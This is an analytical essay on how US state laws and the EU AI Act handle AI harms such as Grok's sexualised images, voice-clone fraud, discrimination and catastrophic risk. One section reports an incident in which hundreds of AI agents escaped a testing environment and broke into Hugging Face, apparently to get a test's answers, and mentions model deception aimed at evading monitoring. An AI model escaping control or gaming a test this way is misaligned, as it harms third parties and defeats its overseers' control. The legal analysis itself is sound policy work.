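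With a sample of this size, chance could shift the estimate of 3 million by only about 1%. The estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so chance could shift it by about a fifth. Misclassification is a bigger concern, because the centre used AI to help classify the images. The centre also did not assess whether the people in the images had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out. The numbers of victims and illegal images are therefore unknown.

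xAI had trained a model large enough for the US states' threshold laws, but California's law did not help the women in the pictures because fake sexual images are not among the events it lists. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, in the middle of the episode. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, its main model in 2025, which is five times the states' threshold. The image generator that made the pictures was linked to the chatbot and may have needed much less compute, but xAI was still a developer of the kind these laws cover.

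Regulators used other laws. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop, citing state laws on sexual images, and the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's online platform law. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also opened an investigation, which could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X as saying that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

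X restricted the feature on 14 January, but Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people in images. Five months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. In October, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its own investigation.

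### The rules that apply, and to whom

Four sets of rules bear directly on these harms, and only the newest puts a duty on the companies that provide the AI.

| Rule | Who carries the duty | What the rule concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud law | The swindler | Deceiving someone for money |
| US ruling on AI voices in robocalls (2024) | The caller | Calling people without their consent |
| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | People who publish images, and online platforms | Publishing intimate images and failing to remove them |
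| EU ban on nudification (2026) | Providers and professional users of AI systems | Offering or using AI to make intimate images without consent |

In January 2024, a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The next month the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers therefore need prior consent, and people who receive unlawful calls can sue for at least $500 each. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire call, $6 million. It could fine him because it knew who he was, but it often does not know who is behind fraudulent calls made from abroad with false numbers.

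The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic fake. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not prohibit offering a tool that makes the fakes.

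The EU's AI Act has prohibited nudification tools, which make clothed people in photographs appear naked, since 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban, which applies to a provider if the system's purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Providers also have to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. The ban applies regardless of the model's size, so it can cover a general chatbot like Grok as easily as a small undressing app.

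However, the regulation's ban does not cover realistic pictures of partly nude people if they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok's users requested would therefore fall outside the ban, although a separate prohibition covers sexual abuse material involving children. The estimate of 3 million sexualised images is a poor guide to how many the ban would have prevented.

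The ban on using such systems also has a gap, because it applies only to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a schoolboy makes a fake sexual image of a classmate at home, only national criminal law applies to him. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make sharing such fakes a crime, but they have until June 2027.

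Open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, were a difficult case for the drafters. AlgorithmWatch (2026), an organisation that studies automated decision-making, argued in April that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when other people misuse their systems. The final rules partly follow this argument. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) explains that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result, which is treated as a new system. This seems fair to the original developer, but the authorities have to find whoever made the change.

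The duties on providers are weaker for voice cloning. The AI Act requires providers of audio-generating systems to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form, whatever the model's size, but a pensioner who receives a scam call cannot detect the mark. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 makes people liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice without permission. The law would rarely apply to voice-cloning tools, because most have lawful purposes, such as dubbing films or giving a voice to people who are losing their own.

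### Is it enough that misuse is illegal?

Deceiving Arup's employee was a crime regardless of the software used, but police had announced no arrests by the time Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim.

Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute, Engadget reports. No police force could have investigated each request, so it was impractical to rely on punishing users. X could change what Grok did for everyone at once, and tried to in January with an incomplete restriction. This is a good argument for putting duties on the companies that run such systems as well as on their users.

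Companies do not always take precautions without such a duty. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no technical means of checking that the speaker had agreed to the cloning. Users typically only had to tick a box. Better checks would stop some fraud, but a determined fraudster could instead run an open model on their own computer.

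Lawmakers can also put duties on companies other than developers. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. This gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, whether or not the fraudster used AI. The scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and charities, so it would not have helped a company like Arup.

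Platforms are an obvious place to act against fake sexual images, and in September Ofcom (2026) told technology firms that they had only weeks to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes. But *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU's platform rules fail victims partly because the strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. The Digital Services Act's size threshold thus has much the same weakness as a compute threshold. The rules also take effect only after the harm is done, and they depend on victims to find and report the images.

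A search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) found 50 MEPs, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight, all women, were depicted outright in images that were still online. Another 22 were the subject of pages that linked their biography or portrait to a tool for making such images. These links often provided a means of abuse, but they do not prove that anyone used it.

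The EU's ban is meant to act earlier, by removing the tools. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. They had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. To avoid harming anyone, Mantzarlis and his co-author tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who did not exist. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The ban protects only identifiable people, so the test does not prove that the sites broke it. However, their main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent. At least two of the sites sent pictures to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

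One day is too short a time to judge the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps. Only one site seemed to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), and it was subject to Estonian law. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but they may mean little to operators whom the authorities cannot identify or reach. Pressure on app stores, search engines and hosting companies will probably matter more. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* says the Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

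Some countries are not ready to enforce the ban, even against companies they can reach. National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, but 81 MEPs warned in November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for it (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). Victims can also go to court if they can find out who runs the site.

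## California, New York and Illinois: fifty deaths or a billion dollars

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. His reasons resembled those of critics of compute thresholds. Newsom (2024) told the state senate that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill targeted. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, was involved in critical decisions or used sensitive data.

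Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53 into law. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It also leaves out small models and does not consider whether a model is used in risky settings or for critical decisions.

### From strict duties to disclosure

The two bills differ mainly in what they require of developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis for California legislators, compares them. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have required outside audits and prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused harm, the fine for a first offence could have reached 10% of the cost of the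 computing used to train it, or $10 million if the computing cost $100 million.

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish basic facts such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report regularly to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from models it uses internally. The law lists topics the plan must cover but otherwise leaves its content to the developer. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

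Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, though the two bills are quite similar in scope. SB 53 has no minimum training cost, which makes it slightly broader, but its revenue test makes it narrower. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model and escape the main duties.

Newsom's change of mind can also be read more charitably. In his veto message, he also complained that SB 1047 lacked a basis in evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes that law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. A governor could reasonably refuse to impose strict rules on an uncertain basis and then accept a law that makes companies reveal what they know. On present harms, Newsom pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the 30 days before the veto.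 This is the defenders' argument that a catastrophe law can be narrow because other laws cover the remaining harms.

### The definition, clause by clause

SB 53's main duties depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, gives in full. The definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a harm. Because it covers only frontier models, no harm from a smaller model can legally count as a catastrophic risk. The words "development" and "storage" extend the definition to dangers that arise before a model's release, such as a developer losing control of it during testing.

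The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The two cannot be combined, so an event that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither test. Property can be intangible, but according to the committee, a fall in the value of shares does not count. Lost privacy, liberty or opportunities do not count toward either threshold.

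All of this harm must arise from "a single incident", a term the law does not define. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
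- evading the control of its developer or user.

The clause on human oversight appears to exclude some deadly cyberattacks that people direct. If a criminal gang uses a model to attack a hospital network and 60 patients die, the definition does not appear to cover the attack as long as the gang supervises it and the model obeys. A model that helps a person make a nerve agent is covered, because the weapons clause allows for a human in charge.

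The law also excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot excuse its chatbot's advice on pathogens by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. The other exclusions are lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not contribute materially.

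### What changed in drafting

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were wider in most respects. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* (July 2025) describes the bill as it stood that month. Comparing it with the final text shows how much a few words can change the bill's scope.

| | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
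| Extent of the event | "A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "A single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control that a developer must report | If it causes death, injury or financial damage | If it causes death or injury |

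Halving the casualty threshold brought more events within the law. The other changes in the table excluded events, and the most important for diffuse harm was the removal of "scheme, or course of conduct". Under the July wording, the imaginary $1.2 billion fraud against 600,000 people described earlier would have counted as one scheme if a model had run it with little human help. Under the final wording, a lawyer could still argue that one campaign is one incident, but the argument is weaker because the legislature removed the broader phrase.

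According to the committee's September analysis, the legislature narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Besides changing the definition, the amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in late 2025, and the state later amended it to resemble California's law. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that all three states use the same compute and revenue thresholds and virtually identical definitions of catastrophic risk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, gives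 New York's figures as 100 people and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, but it seems to describe the act before its amendment.

The three laws differ in enforcement. New York and Illinois can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million and require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped to shape the Illinois bill, says the auditor will check whether a company complies with its own safety plan. A company could therefore pass the audit and still release a risky model.

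None of these differences adds another kind of harm. Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, said the dangers it addressed were not theoretical, citing the first "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack that used AI systems against a municipal water utility. The law probably covers neither. Expert help from a model counts only if it concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so a gunman's conversations with a chatbot fall outside the definition. The attack on the utility would count only if the damage had been enormous and the AI had either acted without meaningful human oversight or escaped control.

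### Five harms under the definition

The table applies the definition to five harms. Four of them have happened, and the autonomous theft is invented.

| Harm | Frontier model? | Listed kind of event? | Enough harm in one incident? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased benefits model | No | No | No | Out |
| $25 million theft with cloned voices | Almost certainly not | No, people directed it | No | Out |
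| Mass production of sexual images | Unclear for the image generator | No | No | Out |
| Autonomous theft of $1.2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | In |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Probably | Yes | No | Out |

A benefits model like Rotterdam's is far too small to count as a "frontier model", but lowering the threshold would not bring it under these laws. Suppose a welfare office replaced its old program with one of the largest chatbots, and a single faulty update cut off a million people overnight, costing them over $1 billion. The model would be large enough, and the harm would arguably come from one incident. The laws still would not cover that harm, because the list of events includes neither wrongly refusing benefits nor discrimination.

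The model-size threshold also excludes the theft from Arup if the thieves used ordinary voice-cloning tools, and the loss was too small in any case. Even a $2 billion theft by the same method would fall outside the definition, because humans ran the operation.

xAI is the size of developer these laws are meant for, but the events they list do not include producing sexual images, as Grok did. A model that blackmailed women with such images without being instructed to would come closer to qualifying, since extortion is listed, but the harm to each woman would probably count as a separate incident.

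If unsupervised agents running on a frontier model broke into a cryptocurrency exchange and stole $1.2 billion in one night, the theft would satisfy every clause, provided the risk was foreseeable and material. It would not qualify if a human had directed the agents or if they had stolen $900 million.

Even when the law covers a harm, it does relatively little about it. Large developers have to assess the risk of such a theft and explain how they manage it, but the exchange's customers would have to rely on other laws to recover their money.

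### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to the complaint California later filed against OpenAI, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents were apparently trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents gained access to five customer datasets.

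This attack was close to what California's legislature had feared, since the opening findings of SB 53 name both AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as catastrophic dangers. It also fits two of the law's listed events, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. But it does not meet the casualty or damage thresholds, because nobody died and access to five datasets is far from $1 billion in damage.

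OpenAI might still have had to report the attack as a "critical safety incident", which the law defines separately. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a loss of control causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

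Only the clause on deception could plausibly apply, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. One could argue that any deception by the agents was still reportable, because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking rather than provoke deception. But Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, calls this a mistake. The July draft might have covered the attack, because it required developers to report a loss of control that caused financial damage, and the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in could have qualified.

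SB 53 is meant to produce evidence, but nothing in it seems to have clearly obliged OpenAI to report the attack by hundreds of agents that had escaped their developer. Such an attack is among the most useful evidence a regulator could have. Singer and colleagues say California still has to secure adequate reporting of serious incidents. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU's rules did make the attack reportable.

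In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law's publishing requirements may cause the company trouble regardless of how much damage the attack did. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including assessments of loss of control. Doing so may have violated SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

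### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older and more general laws, neither of which has a compute threshold or a minimum number of deaths. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law deals with interference with rights that a whole community shares.

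The unfair competition claim rests largely on OpenAI's public statements. The company had assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, but the complaint alleges that it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. OpenAI also admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, Xinhua reports.

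For the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. This lets him sue over danger as well as damage, which helps because the damage in this case was small. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

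California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, though it might count violations differently, for example by counting each misleading statement instead. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders would matter more than the penalties.

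The suit gives some support to defenders of narrow thresholds, because it uses general law to address an event that the specialised law didn't cover. But it came four months after the attack, and only after an investigation in which, according to the complaint, OpenAI withheld details about most of the incidents. A reporting duty would have required OpenAI to give the state some of this information within 15 days. A court still has to decide whether testing AI carelessly can be a public nuisance.

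### The legislature's reasons

The findings at the start of SB 53 explain why it covers only the largest models and companies. The legislature wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

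This partly addresses Newsom's worry about small models, by leaving it to later legislation. But the legislation that the finding anticipates would also concern catastrophes, so it wouldn't help anyone whom a small model has misjudged or defrauded. The law's provisions for updates have the same limit. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The committee notes that these could replace raw compute with a test of a model's capabilities. But the department has no duty to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", so the harm that the law targets stays the same unless the legislature changes it on its own initiative.

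The legislators knew about the harms they were leaving out. The committee's September analysis lists fake pornography and cloned voices among the malicious uses of AI, and it acknowledges that deepfakes, bias and privacy violations have already had real-world effects. It calls widespread harm by malicious actors and loss of human control "less-established", but argues for legislating on them because waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

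The committee relied on marginal risk, the risk a new technology adds to what people already faced, to decide which dangers to list. It took this idea from a group of experts Newsom convened after his veto. The committee reasoned that a search engine can point someone to papers on deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine the papers and guide the person through the work. Each event on SB 53's list involves an ability that once required an expert.

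Marginal risk is a good reason to include biological weapons, but it doesn't explain why the bill omits fraud. AI also makes fraud easier, since it can impersonate a stranger's daughter on the telephone using a few seconds of recorded speech, which used to take unusual talent. More likely, the bill's drafters were looking for sudden, very large harms from the most powerful models, and considered marginal risk only for those.

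### Supporters and opponents

Encode Justice (a youth organisation concerned with AI), the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The committee listed more than 50 registered supporters. Many were groups concerned with catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute, but they also included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California, a council of ironworkers, Oakland Privacy and several children's organisations. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also supported the bill. It wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did, and it approved of the exemptions for smaller companies.

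No union or civil rights group registered as an opponent of the bill, but some may still have disagreed with its scope. The register records only whether an organisation is for or against the bill, and a union may support a narrow law on catastrophes while pressing for separate rules on hiring software. Some well-known civil rights organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, appear on neither side. The committee also warned that groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

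The objections to the bill's scope came from business groups. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, arguing in part that it should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build an influential and potentially risky model. Newsom's expert group had used the same example when it advised against thresholds based on a company's general characteristics, such as revenue.

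The trade associations had the better argument on this point, even if many of their members would gain from a law that also burdened their smaller competitors. A pathogen is just as dangerous when the company whose model helped make it has low sales. But the associations were complaining about how well the law finds dangerous models. Extending it to small developers that "pose risks of catastrophic harm", as they wanted, would not have helped a benefits claimant or a woman in one of Grok's pictures.

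## The European Union: one tier for large models, another for sensitive uses

Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold for the largest models and separate rules on how AI is used. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has both. It covers OpenAI's largest models and a city's welfare-scoring program in different chapters, which impose different duties. An amendment in July 2026 also moved the starting dates of those duties apart.

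### Large general-purpose models

The Act's basic duties for general-purpose models concern documentation and copyright, and they apply to models trained with at least about 10^23 operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a model counts as having systemic risk unless the provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

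The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute and the number of users (Mishcon de Reya, *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*). The Act presumes a high impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) suggests DeepSeek's R1 as a candidate for designation. By its makers' account, R1 used too little compute to meet the threshold, yet it rivalled some of the most advanced models of its time.

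Designation partly addresses the criticism that compute is a poor proxy, because the Commission can correct misclassifications. Designation does not apply to a benefits-scoring program, which is not a general-purpose model.

Lawmakers set the threshold at 10^25 to capture the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A recital in the Act, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the threshold should change as technology does. The Commission can change it without a new law, but the text of Article 51 on its help desk for the Act still gives 10^25.

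More models have approached or passed the threshold. In March 2025, experts drafting guidance for the Commission assumed that it would cover only a small number of models. A year later, Bertuzzi reported that it would likely cover tens. As training runs grow, an unchanged threshold covers more models without covering more kinds of harm.

### Sensitive uses and banned practices

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entries include filtering job applications and deciding on promotions or dismissals. The essential services entries include scoring people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who receives public benefits or has to repay them. The list applies regardless of a system's size, so it can cover systems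 like the Dutch benefits models. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but never those that profile people.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (those in the EU's Charter, such as privacy and non-discrimination). It must also check the system's data for bias, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies and some companies must assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, which the parents in the Dutch childcare scandal could not get. AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, is also high-risk.

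Article 5 bans some practices outright, regardless of how much compute was used to train the system. An employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, or use AI to predict from a personality profile alone that a person will commit a crime. The nudification ban of December 2026 is also part of Article 5.

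One product can involve both tiers. Suppose a small company builds a CV-screening program on top of one of the largest chatbot models. The model's developer has systemic-risk duties, while the small company that provides the program and the employer that uses it both have high-risk duties. If the program marks down applicants with foreign names, the bias may well come from the text the developer used to train the model. A long dispute over the EU's Code of Practice concerned whether the developer should have to look for such bias.

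### Discrimination in four versions of the Code

The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice, and around 1,000 stakeholders took part. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

When the drafting began, the Commission itself described discrimination as a possible systemic risk. Its questions and answers of November 2024, reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024), gave "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example, next to help with chemical or biological weapons. Discrimination's place in the Code then changed:

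| Version | Risks that every signatory had to assess | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; weapons of mass destruction; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Mandatory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; weapons of mass destruction; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Mandatory, except for deliberate misuse |
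| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; weapons of mass destruction; loss of control; manipulation | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must consider it, but assess it fully only if they find it systemic |

Even the first draft displeased some civil society groups. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, complained that it neglected proven risks to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024). Hugging Face predicted in *EU AI Act* that better-evidenced risks would receive too few resources, and that developers might handle them badly by examining the model without the context of its use. The concern about context gives some support to the drafters' later view that discrimination is better dealt with where people use AI.

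The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024), described discrimination more precisely and gave two examples of the risk. In one, many organisations use a model for important automated decisions and so discriminate illegally against large numbers of people. In the other, developers build applications on a model and its discriminatory patterns pass into all of them, as in the CV-screening example. Companies also had to consider a list of additional risks that included privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent.

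In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination to the lower list and made the whole list optional. Their summary of changes, quoted by Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, describes risk tiers as "mandatory only for selected systemic risks". Risk tiers are levels of danger that a company defines in advance, including one it would not accept. Companies therefore had to set an unacceptable level of danger for weapons and cyberattacks, but not for discrimination.

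### The drafters' reasons

According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the drafters thought the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The drafters, who decided what the narrow rule would cover, were giving the usual defence of narrow thresholds.

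Convenience for companies was another reason. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter to the responsible commissioner, quotes the chairs of the drafting groups, who wanted to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by adopting an approach that "many companies are already using". The signatories replied that only one of the company safety policies the chairs cited made a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's policies, for example, left out bias and discrimination.

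This objection matters because those policies were voluntary, and companies chose to write them mainly about severe dangers from future models. If regulators adopt the same list because it is familiar, the companies have in effect chosen which harms the law that regulates them will target. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues also report that a participant in a workshop on the Code spoke of reducing the demands on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. That remark is anonymous and doesn't prove that pressure from companies decided the matter.

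The legal argument concerned the Act's definition of systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The drafters read this to mean that a risk qualifies only if it comes from abilities found in the most advanced models. Discrimination seems to fail this test, since a model as simple as Rotterdam's can discriminate.

However, the second draft had included the same phrase among the considerations for choosing the mandatory risks, along with whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess the risk. The resulting list included discrimination, so in December 2024 the drafters apparently thought it was close enough to the definition and that developers could test for it. By March they were reading the definition more strictly, though its wording had not changed.

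Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues argue that large-scale adoption can make a risk systemic even if the model has no advanced capabilities, and they cite a letter in which the Act's lead negotiators took the same view. Caroli helped write the Act as a European Parliament staff member. Their argument is not very convincing as a reading of the definition's wording, which mentions a model's reach as one reason a risk may have a significant impact but still requires the risk to be specific to advanced capabilities.

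The critics' reading fits the rest of the Act better. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its impact, including its number of users. If only risks from the most advanced abilities counted, the Commission could designate a popular but less capable model and leave its provider with no systemic risk to assess. CDT also notes that a recital in the Act lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk.

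CDT cites evidence that discrimination can also depend on advanced capabilities. In the research it cites, larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against it. This suggests that developers shouldn't assume a more capable model is fairer without testing it, though a finding about one dialect doesn't show that discrimination in general grows with model size.

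Academic usage also supports the critics. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) reviews 86 papers and sorts the systemic risks in them into 13 categories, with separate categories for discrimination, loss of control and environmental damage. The lead author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so working for a group concerned with catastrophe evidently doesn't rule out counting discrimination as a systemic risk.

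But the taxonomy is a weak guide to what the Code should have required, because it is "purely descriptive". It lists the risks researchers call systemic without indicating whether each is specific to advanced capabilities, whether a developer could test for it, or whether another law deals with it better. A regulator who made all 13 categories mandatory would still have to decide how to measure each one and how much harm to accept.

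### Whether other laws fill the gap

CDT examined the laws that the drafters named and found gaps in each. Most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to systems built for particular purposes, not to the models inside them, and a system that contains a very large model may not be high-risk. For example, if a landlord asks an ordinary chatbot to rank prospective tenants, neither tier clearly requires anyone to test for discrimination, because Annex III does not list private renting and the Code's mandatory list does not include discrimination. European equality law prohibits the landlord from discriminating by race, but a rejected tenant would have to suspect discrimination before they could challenge it.

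CDT argues that even the provider of a high-risk system may not have to address bias that comes from the underlying model. The Act's risk-management duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving adequate technical information, and CDT concludes that a flaw in someone else's model would fall outside it.

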